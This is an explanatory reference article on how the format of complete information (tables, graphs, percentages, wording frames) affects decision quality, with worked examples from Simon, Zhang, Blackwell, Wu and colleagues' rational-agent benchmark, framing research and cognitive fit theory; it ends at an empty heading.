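# How presentation format affects decisions when the information is complete

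## What "complete information" and "format" mean

Presentation format is the form in which given facts appear to the person who has to use them, such as a table, a graph, a paragraph, a percentage or a count. Information is complete when the facts on the page, together with the rules of the task, contain everything a careful person would need to find the best choice. Psychologists, economists and designers of computer displays study why people with complete information still choose worse with some formats than with others, how much they lose as a result, and whether one format suits everybody.

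Number scrabble, a game devised by the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, shows how facts can be complete and still hard to use. Two players take turns picking digits from 1 to 9, and each digit can be picked only once. The first to hold three digits that add up to 15 wins. Suppose the first player holds 2, 3 and 9, the second player holds 4 and 8, and it is the second player's turn. The digits 1, 5, 6 and 7 are left, and only one of them guarantees the second player a win.

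To find the winning move, the player has to add each free digit to 4 and to 8, the two digits in hand. Picking 1 creates one threat, because 1 + 8 needs a 6, which is free. Picking 5 also creates only one, because 5 + 4 needs a 6, but 5 + 8 needs the 2, which the opponent has. Picking 7 creates none. Picking 6 creates two, because 6 + 4 needs a 5 and 6 + 8 needs a 1, and both are free. The opponent can take only one of them, so 6 wins.

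Now write the nine digits in a magic square, in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. No other three digits have that sum, so collecting 15 is the same thing as completing a line, and number scrabble turns out to be noughts and crosses. On the right is the position just described, with crosses for the first player and noughts for the second:

```
2  7  6          X  .  .
9  5  1          X  .  .
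4  3  8          O  X  O
```

Most people who played the game as children will spot the top right corner, which is the 6, without adding anything up. It opens the right-hand column and the diagonal at once.

### Two kinds of equivalence

Simon (1978), in *On the Forms of Mental Representation*, distinguished two ways in which formats can be equivalent, and Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, applied the distinction to diagrams and text. Two formats are *informationally equivalent* when a reader could infer from either one everything the other contains. They are *computationally equivalent* when, in addition, any conclusion that comes easily and quickly from one comes just as easily and quickly from the other. The list of digits and the square are informationally but not computationally equivalent. An ideal reasoner, who makes every inference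 instantly and without effort, would play equally well with both.

Simon illustrated this with a geometry problem. In rectangle ABCD, side AB is twice as long as BC, E is the midpoint of AB, and F is the midpoint of CD. Does the line EF cross the diagonal AC inside the rectangle? One could reason from the sentences and the axioms of geometry, which is laborious. One could also use coordinates. With D at (0, 0), C at (2, 0) and A at (0, 1), the line EF is x = 1 and the diagonal is y = 1 − x/2, so they meet at (1, ½), which is inside the rectangle. Or one could draw the figure and see that the lines cross inside it.

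Many everyday comparisons are between formats that are not informationally equivalent. A line chart without value labels omits the exact monthly figures that a table gives. "8%" omits the group size that "80 of 1,000" gives, and "rare" omits the number altogether. If people decide worse with the version that has less information, the missing facts may fully explain the difference, in which case the result is not evidence about format.

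### Where the extra cost comes from

Larkin and Simon divided problem solving into *search* (finding the pieces of information that belong together), *recognition* (noticing that they match something the solver knows how to use) and *inference* (drawing the new conclusion). Equivalent formats can differ in how much effort each step takes, and the difference is larger for some steps than for others.

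Larkin and Simon's clearest example of search is a pulley problem. Two weights hang in balance from ropes and three pulleys, and the task is to find the ratio of the second weight to the first. The answer is 5, and reaching it takes seven short inferences, such as "this rope has a tension of 1, so the same rope on the other side of the pulley also has a tension of 1". Larkin and Simon wrote the problem as a list of formal statements and simulated a solver reading down the list. The solver had to examine 138 elements over the seven steps. The first step alone took 25, because its rule applies only if no other rope holds up the weight, and the solver had to read the whole list to check that. With the diagram, the solver makes the same seven inferences, but looking at a rope also shows what it touches. The solver moves from weight to rope to pulley with at most two places to go next, and the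 few false starts fail immediately.

(The figure of 138 is a property of the model. Larkin and Simon assumed a particular way of reading down the list, and a person who made notes would presumably do better. It illustrates a mechanism and does not measure a human cost.)

Recognition depends more on visual perception. Few people notice that a set of points forms a smooth curve with a peak in the middle when they see the points as a table of x and y values, but they notice at once on a graph. Larkin and Simon thought that recognition mattered at least as much as search, and they applied this to diagrams of things that have no location in space. On a supply-and-demand graph, for example, a tax of a fixed amount per unit raises the supply curve by that amount. Readers can then see from the new crossing point that the price rises by less than the tax and that people buy less. Both conclusions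 also follow from the equations, but readers would have to derive them.

Inference varies least between formats, provided that the solver has equivalent rules for both. But some people have more powerful rules than others. On the same board, a chess expert sees an open file (a column of empty squares running towards the opponent's side), while a beginner sees only separate empty squares. For this reason Larkin and Simon concluded that diagrams help only people who know how to use them. They added that a diagram can also group the wrong things together and help nobody.

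All of this is analysis and simulation, but Zhang (1993) tested people in *The Interaction between Perceptual and Cognitive Processes*, giving each of 80 students one of four versions of noughts and crosses. The winning sets were straight lines in the first version, digits adding up to 15 in the second, circles that shared a shape in the third, and circles that shared a colour in the fourth. The students played against a computer that always moved first and never lost, so the best they could do was draw. Their goal was ten draws in a row within 50 games. Students with lines reached this goal most often, followed by those with colours. Those with digits and shapes tied for last.

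To get a draw, a student had to answer the computer's first move by taking the centre (the digit 5), then take a side (an odd digit), and after that only block. Students with lines tended to choose the centre, which has the most lines running through it. Students with digits preferred large ones and picked 5 about as often as chance would predict. Zhang had expected the preference for large digits because they seem to reach 15 faster. Zhang concluded that the versions differed in difficulty mainly because each display suggested different opening moves, though the effort of perceiving and calculating also played a part. If that is right, an ill-suited format can suggest a wrong answer that looks sensible, as well as slow people down.

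Another possible explanation is that students already knew noughts and crosses. Zhang thought a second experiment made this unlikely, because lines, colours and shapes were about equally easy in it. But everybody succeeded in that experiment, so it could hardly have shown an advantage from familiarity, and I think the question is still open.

Zhang, Johnson and Wang (1998), in *Isomorphic Representations Lead to the Discovery of Different Forms*, repeated the comparison with 90 new students and the line, colour and digit versions. Students again needed the most games to master the digit version. Any two even digits were a correct pair of opening moves, but many successful students in the digit group found one sequence that worked, such as 2 and then 4, and repeated it for all ten draws. Fewer did so with lines or colours. Two students with the same score could therefore understand the game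 quite differently, so scores alone would not have shown the format's full effect.

### Having the facts, using them, and choosing well

Every student in these experiments had access to all the facts, but they differed in what they managed to do with them. This matters in practice because requiring a company to disclose a fee gives customers access to it but doesn't by itself help them compare it with another fee. When someone with complete information makes what looks like a poor choice, they may have overlooked a figure, misread it, or read it correctly but failed to combine it with the others. They may also have understood everything and wanted something else, in which case the choice wasn't a mistake.

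No one can say that a format made decisions worse without a standard of decision quality, and the right standard depends on the task.

The simplest measure is whether people give the correct answer. It applies when the answer doesn't depend on preferences, as with the pulley problem or a question about which of two risks is larger. Correctness is easy to score, but it often measures understanding rather than choice. For example, a patient can read a risk correctly without changing their choice of treatment.

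When outcomes are uncertain and there is an agreed way to value them, researchers can define the best choice as the one with the highest expected payoff. This is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a repair costs £30 now, and skipping it carries a one-in-five chance of a £200 bill later. Waiting has an expected cost of 0.2 × £200 = £40, so repairing is better by £10. This standard judges a choice by what the person could have known, so someone who waits and avoids the bill still made the worse choice. However, people may reasonably care about risk as well as averages, and then expected payoff alone can't determine which choice is best for them. The standard works best in experiments that pay participants by a known rule.

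Outside the laboratory, researchers seldom know what people want, so the safest way to judge a decision is by whether the person avoided a plainly worse option. If two phone contracts are identical except that one costs more however much the customer uses it, no ordinary taste justifies choosing the more expensive one. However, this standard identifies only glaring errors and can't be used to judge choices between options that each have some advantage.

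Speed, confidence and liking for a display are also worth measuring, but they are different from decision quality, because people can decide quickly and confidently and still be wrong.

### Three claims that need different evidence

"Format matters" can mean that some formats work better on average, that the best format depends on the task, or that the best format depends on the person. Cox argued in *Representation construction, externalised cognition and individual differences* that good reasoning with a display depends on the combination of the display's properties, its match to the task, and what the reader brings. That seems right in general, but evidence for one of the three claims is not evidence for the others.

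Researchers can measure an average difference between informationally equivalent formats by randomly assigning people to them, giving everyone the same task and comparing the results, as Zhang's first experiment did. Such an experiment supports a conclusion about the particular displays tested, but it does not show that graphs are generally better than numbers. In *External Cognition*, Scaife and Rogers suspected that nobody had a clear account of how graphical displays work partly because the displays vary so much, from diagrams and maps to animations and virtual reality.

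To show that the best format depends on the task, researchers must compare the same formats on at least two tasks and find that their ranking changes. *Informational equivalence but computational differences?* (Waszek, 2023) gives an example in which the ranking must change. A university keeps paper files on its students, shelved by student number. Finding a file by number is quick, and new files simply go at the end, but finding a file by name means going through the shelves one file at a time. If the files are shelved alphabetically instead, finding a name is quick, but archivists have to insert new files in the middle and keep shifting the rest. The files hold the same facts in both arrangements, and which arrangement is better depends on the request. Psychologists call the corresponding idea about people and displays cognitive fit.

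Zhang's second experiment tested something close to this with 60 students. The computer opened in the centre, which changed the replies that led to a draw. Shapes, which had tied with digits for last, now did about as well as lines and colours, while digits were still the hardest. So the task affected the size of the gaps between formats, but the best format did not become the worst, and a designer who had chosen lines for the first task would have had no reason to switch.

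The claim about persons is the hardest to establish. Researchers have to measure some characteristic of the readers, assign formats at random, and find that one group does better with format A while another does better with format B, a pattern known as a crossover interaction. A difference in the size of the benefit is not enough. In an invented example, icons raise correct answers from 40% to 70% among weaker readers and from 80% to 85% among stronger ones. The weaker readers gain more, but both groups do better with icons, so everyone should get them. There would be a case for giving the groups different formats only if icons lowered the stronger readers' score, say to 75%.

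Numeracy and graph literacy are two of the characteristics that researchers measure most often. *Numeracy* is skill in understanding and using numbers, especially proportions and probabilities. A numerate person knows, for example, that 1 in 1,000 is 0.1% and that a risk of 1 in 50 is larger than a risk of 1 in 100. *Graph literacy* is skill in reading graphs and drawing conclusions from them, which includes checking where the axis starts before comparing the heights of two bars. A person can be good at one and poor at the other, and neither skill is the same as a preference for numbers or pictures.

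There are theoretical reasons to expect such skills to matter. Waszek argues that we can compare formats only relative to a particular way of using them, so a novice and an expert looking at the same diagram are computationally working with different representations. Larkin and Simon made a similar point about physics students who "refuse to draw diagrams", saying that a diagram is largely useless to students who lack the rules for reasoning from it. A diagram that helps experts but not novices shows only an unequal benefit. A crossover would also require another format that works better than the diagram for novices but worse for experts.

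Crossovers of that kind clearly exist in extreme cases. If the same Serbian text is printed in Cyrillic and in Roman letters, people who read only one of the alphabets will do better with the version in that alphabet. It is an open question whether crossovers also occur among people who can all read both formats to some extent but differ in how well, as is true of most adults with tables and bar charts.

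## Measuring what a format costs a decision-maker

One way to measure how much a format worsens people's decisions is to compare the decisions they make from a display with the decisions an ideal reasoner would make from it. Format would not matter to an ideal reasoner, because the same information supports the same decision however it is presented. For example, one driver might read that there is a 30% chance of ice on the road, while another sees a pie chart with 30% of its area shaded. If both understand their forecasts, they now believe the same thing about the road, and if they also have the same car and the same errand, the same decision is best for both.

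### Why format makes no difference to an ideal reader

*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) gave this argument a general form. Blackwell used "experiment" for any source of evidence with known probabilities of producing each observation in each possible state of the world. One experiment is *more informative* than another if, in every decision problem, it lets people achieve any expected losses they could achieve with the other. Blackwell proved that every experiment is equivalent to one that reports only how probable the observation makes each state, if all states start out equally probable. Once an ideal reader has worked out those probabilities, nothing else about the observation can improve a decision.

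The step from display to decision goes through Bayes' rule. When an ideal reader sees display v, the probability they give to state θ is

P(θ | v) = P(v and θ) / P(v)

and they choose the action with the highest expected payoff under those probabilities. Redrawing a set of tables as graphs gives each v a new appearance. As long as different tables become different graphs, every probability in the formula stays the same, and so does the best action.

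If the redrawing merges some cases, as when a forecaster replaces both 12% and 14% with "low", the formats are no longer equivalent, and an ideal reader does at least as well with the percentages whatever the decision is. Blackwell proved that this holds for any two sources if someone can produce the second from the first, adding random noise if necessary. For two possible states, he also proved the converse, that if the first source is at least as good for every decision, someone can produce the second from it. Other mathematicians then extended this to experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953) removed that restriction in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*.

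Many pairs of sources cannot be ranked this way. For example, a forecast of temperature alone is better for a gardener worried about frost, while a forecast of wind alone is better for a sailor. Informationally equivalent formats always rank equally, so any difference in results must come from how people read and use them.

### A scale from not looking to reading perfectly

*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a scale for scoring experiments. It compares the people in each experiment with a hypothetical ideal reader who faces the same displays, choices and payoffs. The ideal reader also knows how often each state occurs and how the displays relate to the states.

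The *rational baseline* is the average payoff of an ideal reader who never looks at the display and always takes the action that does best on average. The *rational benchmark* is the average payoff of an ideal reader who does look, using the most helpful display if the experiment compares several. The difference between them is the *value of information*, the most that looking at a display could add to the average payoff in that task.

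People's actual score is their average payoff. Wu and colleagues also calculate a *calibrated score*, which is what an observer would earn by making the best use of a person's choices. The observer sees only those choices, but knows from long records how often each choice goes with each state. For example, if the person says "no rain" mainly on days when it rains, the observer can take an umbrella whenever the person says it.

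With S(a, θ) for the payoff of action a in state θ, and c for the person's choice, the definitions are:

```
baseline          =  max over a of  Σθ P(θ) S(a, θ)
ideal score       =  Σv P(v) × [ max over a of  Σθ P(θ | v) S(a, θ) ]
calibrated score  =  Σc P(c) × [ max over a of  Σθ P(θ | c) S(a, θ) ]
```

The benchmark is the highest ideal score among the displays. Wu and colleagues then divide the gap between the benchmark and people's actual score into three losses, each as a share of the value of information:

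| Loss | Formula | Source of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Information loss | (benchmark − ideal score with this display) / value of information | The display omits something useful |
| Belief loss | (ideal score with this display − calibrated score) / value of information | People's choices fail to distinguish cases that differ |
| Optimization loss | (calibrated score − actual score) / value of information | People distinguish the cases but choose the wrong action |

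Information loss doesn't depend on people at all, so researchers can calculate it before recruiting anyone.

### Salting a car park

Wu and colleagues illustrate the scale with an invented forecasting experiment. Participants decide whether to salt a car park overnight. The expected low is always 5°C, but the standard deviation, a measure of how far the actual low may differ from 5°C, is equally likely to be 2, 3, 4 or 5 degrees. A larger standard deviation means a larger chance of freezing. Participants lose 10 points if they salt and the temperature stays above freezing, and 100 points if they don't salt and it falls to freezing or below. Otherwise they lose nothing.

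If p is the chance of freezing, the expected score is −100p without salt and −10(1 − p) with salt:

| Spread | Chance of freezing | Score without salt | Score with salt | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62% | −0.62 | −9.94 | No salt |
| 3 | 4.78% | −4.78 | −9.52 | No salt |
| 4 | 10.56% | −10.56 | −8.94 | Salt |
| 5 | 15.87% | −15.87 | −8.41 | Salt |

The two choices are equally good when p is 1/11, or about 9.1%. (Wu and colleagues give the threshold as 10%, but this doesn't change any of the four decisions.)

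Someone who never sees the forecast faces an average freezing risk of 7.96%. Never salting scores −7.96 and always salting scores −9.20, so the baseline is −7.96. An ideal reader knows the spread and salts only when it is 4 or 5. The better scores in the four cases average (−0.62 − 4.78 − 8.94 − 8.41) / 4 = −5.69, which is the benchmark. The value of information is therefore 7.96 − 5.69 = 2.27 points a night.

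The imagined researcher compares four displays. One gives only the expected low, one adds a 95% interval, one shades the temperatures by how likely they are, and one is an animation of possible lows. The last three show the spread, so their information loss is zero. The first always reads 5°C, so even an ideal reader learns nothing from it and its information loss is 100%.

The calculation also shows a problem with the incentives. Suppose participants earn $1 a night, plus or minus a cent for each point. An ideal reader would expect to earn about 92.0 cents without looking at the forecast and 94.3 cents after studying it. Many people would reasonably not study it for an extra 2.3 cents, and the researcher might then wrongly conclude that the displays were equally good.

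### Two readers of the same forecast

Suppose two people both see the interval. The first can't tell a spread of 3 from a spread of 4 and so, to be safe, salts for 3, 4 and 5. Their score is (−0.62 − 9.52 − 8.94 − 8.41) / 4 = −6.87, which is better than not looking but well below the benchmark. A colleague who saw only this reader's choices could do no better. The chance of freezing is 0.62% on nights when the reader doesn't salt and averages 10.4% on the other nights, which is above the threshold, so the colleague would make the same choices. The calibrated score is therefore also −6.87, and the entire shortfall counts as belief loss, equal to 52% of the value of information.

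The second reader mistakes a wide interval for a sign of a safe night and salts only for 2 and 3, for an average of (−9.94 − 9.52 − 10.56 − 15.87) / 4, or about −11.5. They would have done much better by ignoring the forecast. Yet their choices separate the risky nights from the safe ones perfectly, so a colleague who did the opposite every time would score −5.69. Their belief loss is therefore zero, and their optimization loss is 255% of the value of information.

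The first reader may need a display that makes 3 and 4 easier to tell apart, while the second needs a one-line explanation of what the interval means. The main practical use of separating the losses is to identify which fix each reader needs.

However, only part of the first reader's loss comes from confusing 3 with 4. An ideal reader who couldn't tell them apart would put the chance of freezing on those nights at 7.67%, the average of the two risks. That is below the threshold, so they would salt on neither and score −6.09. The confusion alone therefore lowers the score by only 0.40 points, or 18% of the value of information. The other 34% comes from salting when the risk, as far as the reader could tell, was below the threshold, which is a mistake of choice.

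The scale misses this because "salt" and "no salt" show little about what the reader believed. With only two possible actions, anyone who beats the baseline has an optimization loss of zero. If changing all their "salt" decisions to "no salt" would raise their score, then always choosing "no salt" would beat the baseline, which no fixed action can do. The same is true in reverse. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that calibration is of limited use with so few actions, and they recommend giving people more responses to choose from or asking directly for probabilities.

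### What happened when Wu and colleagues rescored two experiments

Both experiments had won awards for their design. In the first, *Visual reasoning strategies for effect size judgments and decisions*, Kale, Kay and Hullman (2021) asked people to manage a fantasy sports team. Hiring a new player would raise the team's chance of winning from 50% to one of eight higher levels. Hiring cost $1 million in play money and a win paid $3.17 million, so it was worthwhile only if the chance of winning rose to at least 81.5%. People saw the predicted scores with and without the player as intervals, smooth density curves, animations, or quantile dotplots, in which each dot stands for an equal share of the probability.

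The four displays were equally informative to an ideal reader, and the value of information was $0.20 million on a baseline of $1.57 million. In real bonus money, that was about 51 cents on top of $1.66, which seems enough to make the displays worth looking at. People's hiring decisions beat the baseline with all four displays and came fairly close to the benchmark.

Participants also estimated how likely the team was to score more with the player than without. When Wu and colleagues converted these estimates into the hiring decisions they implied, the scores were closer to the baseline. Kale, Kay and Hullman had noticed that the best display for estimating was not always the best for deciding, and wondered whether people had put less effort into the estimates because they weren't paid for them. But calibration raised the scores for the estimates considerably, so people had taken in much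 of the information but had trouble expressing it. Wu and colleagues suspected that the question was the cause, because it was harder to answer from the displays than a question about the chance of winning. Belief loss for the estimates was lowest with dotplots and highest with animations, perhaps because people stopped watching the animations too soon.

The second experiment was about catching a bus. In *Uncertainty displays using quantile dotplots or cdfs improve transit decision-making*, Fernandes and colleagues (2018) showed people predicted arrival times in various formats and asked when they would go to the stop. Leaving later gave them more time for other activities, but missing the bus meant waiting for one about 30 minutes later. There were three scenarios with different payoffs, in coins:

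| Scenario | Baseline | Benchmark | Baseline as a share of benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,078.7 | 1,171.8 | 92.1% |
| 2 | 767.5 | 852.0 | 90.1% |
| 3 | 1,850.2 | 1,919.4 | 96.4% |

Fernandes and colleagues reported that, with a 50-dot plot, about 80% of decisions would earn more than 90% of the best possible payoff. That threshold was a poor measure of how much the displays helped, because a person who always left at the same well-chosen time would average 90% to 96% of the best payoff without looking at any display. People still scored above this baseline with every format in the first two scenarios, and in the third only the interval fell slightly below it.

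The ranking of formats changed too. Fernandes and colleagues had ranked two formats at the top, the 50-dot plot and the cumulative curve (which shows the chance that the bus will have come by each minute). In the reanalysis, short text descriptions of the probabilities came first in all three scenarios, while the 50-dot plot came fourth, fourth and eighth. I would not treat the new ranking as settled, because Wu and colleagues could not exactly reproduce the original payoffs and averaged over all trials, while the original ranking used only the last trial.

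Text was also the only format that lost information, about 7% at most, so a display that is slightly worse for an ideal reader may still be better for people. By contrast, the display that gave only an average arrival time lost nothing for an ideal reader, who could work out the full range of arrival times from the average because every set of predictions in the experiment had a different one. People could hardly be expected to do that, and in the second scenario their choices reflected only 47% of the available information.

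With the other displays, people's choices reflected more than 60% of it in every scenario. Optimization loss made up much of the rest, and it was greatest with the interval. Many people apparently noticed that the predictions differed but didn't leave at the best time. Some of that loss may have little to do with the display, because experimenters often don't tell participants how often each situation occurs, and optimization loss includes any harm from not knowing this.

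More recent work applies similar measures to other kinds of information. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses the baseline and benchmark to find the most that an explanation could improve a decision. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measures what a signal adds to the information already present in earlier decisions by people or AI systems. A signal that is valuable alone adds nothing if those decisions already reflect it. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) assigns separate values to the operations in a decision, including perception and prediction.

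*How Do Artificial Agents Make Decisions in Light of Visual Data?* (2026) has AI agents look at charts and decide whether to bet, and evaluates their decisions by expected payoff. As in the salt example, a yes-or-no bet reveals little about the probability an agent read from the chart.

### When the choice of words is itself information

All these calculations depend on correctly specifying what the reader has learned. "85% of patients survive" and "15% of patients die" are logically equivalent, yet people rate a treatment more highly when they read the first. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, argued that this need not be irrational. People usually get such statements from a speaker who chose the wording, and the choice can reveal what the speaker knows or thinks. Logically equivalent descriptions are also *information equivalent* only if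 the choice between them reveals nothing relevant to the decision.

Sher and McKenzie's *Framing effects and rationality* gives a short proof that if speakers are more likely to choose a wording when some condition holds than when it doesn't, hearing that wording makes the condition more probable than hearing the alternative would. In an invented example, half of new treatments are better than the standard one. Doctors talk about survival for 80% of the better treatments and 40% of the others, and otherwise talk about deaths. A patient who hears about survival should put the chance that the treatment is better at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 67%. A patient who hears about deaths should put it at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or 25%. An ideal listener would therefore respond differently to the two wordings even though the survival rate is the same.

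Speakers do seem to choose their words in this way. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people reported a research team's record to a manager. They were more likely to mention the number of successes if the team was strong than if it was weak. Listeners also pick up such cues. In another experiment, participants had a full cup of water and an empty one. The experimenter asked them to pour water from one to the other and then put either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on the edge of the table. Those asked for "a half-empty cup" were more likely to choose the cup that had been full than those asked for "a half-full cup".

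An experiment on basketball tested whether such inferences could produce a framing effect. People valued a player more if he "made 40% of his shots" than if he "missed 60%", and those who read "made" tended to give lower guesses of the percentage a typical player makes. The researchers then gave these guesses to a new group, along with a description of the player that included both the 40% and the 60%. The new group also valued the player more when the guess came from someone who had read "made". In a follow-up, people who knew a lot about basketball, and so had less need to guess, showed a much smaller effect, but they were no less susceptible than others to the framing of a medical treatment.

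This is good evidence that inference can produce the effect, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from the words' pleasant or unpleasant associations, which Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe as a common explanation. In *From preference shifts to information leaks*, Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025) ran six experiments with 1,211 people in total. The framing effect consistently shrank when the speaker and listener were competitors, as expected if listeners treat the wording as advice and trust it less from a rival. It shrank only occasionally when the speaker had less freedom to choose the wording, which is harder to reconcile with the inference theory, because listeners should infer less from wording the speaker had little freedom to choose.

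The argument works best for positive and negative descriptions of a single thing, especially when the listener doesn't know what a normal figure would be. It is much weaker for choices between a sure outcome and a gamble. In the best-known example, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, and another has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the certain programme, but when the programmes are described by deaths instead (400 for certain, or a two-thirds chance of 600), most choose the gamble. Each version describes both programmes in the same terms, either lives saved or deaths, so it isn't clear why a speaker who talks about lives saved would be recommending one programme over the other. McKenzie and colleagues accept that nobody has established such a link.

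This example has a different problem with equivalence. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, whereas the description of the gamble covers everyone. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* reports that completing the description of the certain option greatly changes the effect, so part of the classic result may come from the incomplete description.

McKenzie and colleagues also argue that people may have no settled preference between certainty and risk, in which case choosing differently under the two wordings needn't be a mistake. That defence doesn't apply to the salting task, where the payoffs determine the better choice, or to inconsistent choices that add up to a plainly worse result. In a study by Kahneman and Tversky (1984), people chose the sure thing in a problem about gains and the gamble in a problem about losses. Together, these choices were never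 better than the opposite pair and sometimes worse.

Random assignment also complicates experiments on wording. If a coin toss determines whether a participant reads "survive" or "die", the choice of word carries no information about the treatment, and an ideal reader who knew about the coin toss would ignore that choice. A participant who doesn't know may treat it as a clue, which works well with real doctors, but the experimenter will record an error.

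None of this can explain why Zhang's students played better with lines than with digits, or why someone reads an interval backwards. A forecaster's choice of a graph over a table doesn't change the chance of freezing or the cost of salt, though it might show which features of the data the forecaster considers important.

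## Theories of how a format makes a decision harder

Psychologists and information-systems researchers have several theories about what people do differently when the same facts come in a different format. These theories matter for design because a format that only slows people down needs a different remedy from one that leads most of them to the same wrong answer.

### Cognitive fit

Experiments comparing tables with graphs had long produced contradictory results. In 1991, the information-systems researcher Iris Vessey proposed that this was because the experiments had used different kinds of task, and each format suits a different kind.

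A *symbolic task* involves finding exact values, such as the time a train leaves. A *spatial task* involves judging relations or trends, such as whether sales in one region are catching up with sales in another. According to *The Effects of Interruptions, Task Complexity, and Information Presentation* (Speier, Vessey and Valacich, 2003), tables suit symbolic tasks because both require analysis, such as calculation, and graphs suit spatial tasks because both require comparing things by eye.

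Christiaens, Wets and Vanthienen (1998), in *Developing a Decision Support System Using the Cognitive Fit Approach*, describe how a reader uses a display to solve a problem. The reader takes information from the display, works out what the task requires, and combines the two into a mental representation of the problem, which leads to the solution. If the display and the task emphasise the same kind of information, the reader can use similar mental processes for both. In that case, Vessey wrote, "there will be no need to transform the mental representation" (quoted in TheorizeIt's online reference entry *Cognitive fit theory*). Otherwise the reader has to convert one kind of information into the other.

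For their test of the theory, Vessey and Galletta (1991), in *Cognitive Fit*, used a graph and a table of a year's bank deposits and withdrawals, which *Decision making with visualizations* reproduces. Here are four months of invented figures of the same kind:

| | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | £420 | £380 | £510 | £460 |
| Withdrawals | £390 | £410 | £430 | £450 |

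A reader who wants to know how much a customer withdrew in March can find the cell in a table and read £430. With a line graph, they have to find March, pick out the right line, trace across to the axis and judge how far the point lies between two gridlines.

To find the month in which deposits exceeded withdrawals by the most, a reader of the graph looks for where the deposit line is furthest above the withdrawal line. A reader of the table has to do four subtractions, getting 30, −30, 80 and 10, and remember the largest result so far.

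Anyone willing to subtract can find the right month from the table, so that mismatch need only slow the reader down. But nobody can read exactly £430 from a graph without value labels, so some of what looks like poor cognitive fit may be information loss.

According to Speier and colleagues, the theory's general prediction is that a mismatched format makes decisions less accurate, slower, or both. Many results would fit that prediction, but it would count against the theory if people were just as fast and accurate with the mismatched format. Researchers have usually assumed that a mismatch takes extra mental effort, without measuring the effort. Bačić and Henry (2018) measured it in *Task-Representation Fit's Impact on Cognitive Effort* and found that fit affected effort only on more complex tasks, and that effort affected time but not accuracy.

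To apply the theory, someone has to say in advance what kind of task a decision involves. Christiaens and colleagues tried this at a chemical plant, where they interviewed the managers responsible for three quality-control laboratories and identified about 15 important types of decision. To decide whether to unload a delivery of raw material, staff compare its quality with a standard, so they should get a table. To decide whether to renegotiate with a supplier whose quality fluctuates, they look at a trend, so they should get a graph. But classifying the decisions was harder than expected, and some decisions about the production process involved several kinds of task. The theory has no rule for choosing a format for those. A researcher who classifies them after seeing the results could make almost any result fit the theory.

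### Choosing an easier strategy

Cognitive fit theory mostly describes how much readers have to translate the information to reach an answer. But readers may also switch to an easier method. *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1993) argues that people balance effort against accuracy when they choose a strategy.

Suppose a buyer cares equally about three features of a laptop, and a magazine scores each feature out of 10:

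| Laptop | Battery | Screen | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| C | 8 | 6 | 4 |

Reading by row, the buyer can add up each laptop's scores to get 18, 22 and 18, then choose B, which has the highest total. Bettman, Johnson and Payne (1989), in *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice*, measured effort by breaking strategies into elementary steps such as reads, additions and comparisons. Choosing this way takes nine reads, six additions and two comparisons, or 17 steps.

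Reading by column, the buyer can look only at the battery scores and choose the highest. This takes three reads and two comparisons, or 5 steps, and leads to A, which is 4 points worse. (People who read by column don't have to ignore the other columns. The buyer could also compare A with B one feature at a time, get +2, −4 and −2, and correctly prefer B.)

The shortcut saves 12 steps but loses 4 points, which may be sensible if the stakes are low. In *Effort and Accuracy in Choice*, Johnson and Payne (1985) used a computer simulation to estimate the effort and accuracy of several strategies for choosing between risky options.

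Kleinmuntz and Schkade (1993), in *Information Displays and Decision Processes*, applied the same idea to displays. They argued that the form, organisation and sequence of information change how much effort people expect each strategy to take and how accurate they expect it to be.

In the laptop example, the form would change if the magazine used words instead of scores. The buyer can easily see that 8 is 4 more than 4, but not how much better a "good" screen is than a "fair" one. Adding up the ratings would therefore be harder, though rejecting every laptop with a "poor" rating would still be easy. The organisation would change if each laptop had its own web page. The buyer would then have to visit all three pages to compare batteries, but could read the other scores while there with little extra effort. The sequence would change if a shop listed the laptops in order of battery life. Finding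 the best battery would then take one read instead of five steps. A supermarket that lists products in order of unit price makes comparing prices easier in the same way.

People do seem to change strategies like this. Johnson, Payne and Bettman (1988) showed people probabilities as either simple decimals or complicated fractions with the same value. Most people would find £45 × 0.8 much easier to work out than £45 × 156/195, although the answers are the same. Stone and Schkade (1989) report in *Numeric and Linguistic Information Representation in Multiattribute Choice* that people who saw the fractions used strategies that needed less calculation. Jarvenpaa (1989) extended this kind of research to graphs in *The Effect of Task Demands and Graphical Format on Information Processing Strategies*, and concluded that weighing mental effort against benefits was a good basis for designing them.

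Stone and Schkade also ran their own experiment, in which 24 business students chose between computer systems rated on four features. The ratings were numbers in one session and words in the other, and the students knew which word stood for which number. A computer hid each rating until the student moved the cursor over it, so the researchers could record what students looked at and in what order. With numbers, students compared more ratings and were more likely to look at one feature across several systems. With words, they were more likely to read about one system at a time, and they eliminated systems more often. But their choices did not differ systematically between the two formats.

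The experiment could show that the format changed how students decided, but it was poorly suited to showing whether they decided worse. Every system's ratings added up to 24, so a student who cared equally about the four features couldn't make a bad choice.

Students in this experiment also tended to spend less time when they read about one system at a time. This result fits the theory poorly, because earlier research had suggested that comparing one feature at a time was easier. Stone and Schkade suggested that reading by system was quicker because all four features used the same five ratings, which made them easy to combine. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the results. Almost any behaviour can look like an attempt to save effort unless researchers estimate the effort beforehand, as Johnson and Payne did with their simulation.

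Unlike cognitive fit theory, this account implies that a bad format can make decisions faster, because people who would otherwise have calculated give up and take a shortcut. It also implies that higher stakes should lead some of them to calculate. In the car-park example, where studying the forecast was worth only 2.3 cents a night, poor decisions might disappear if the payment were larger.

### Using numbers as displayed

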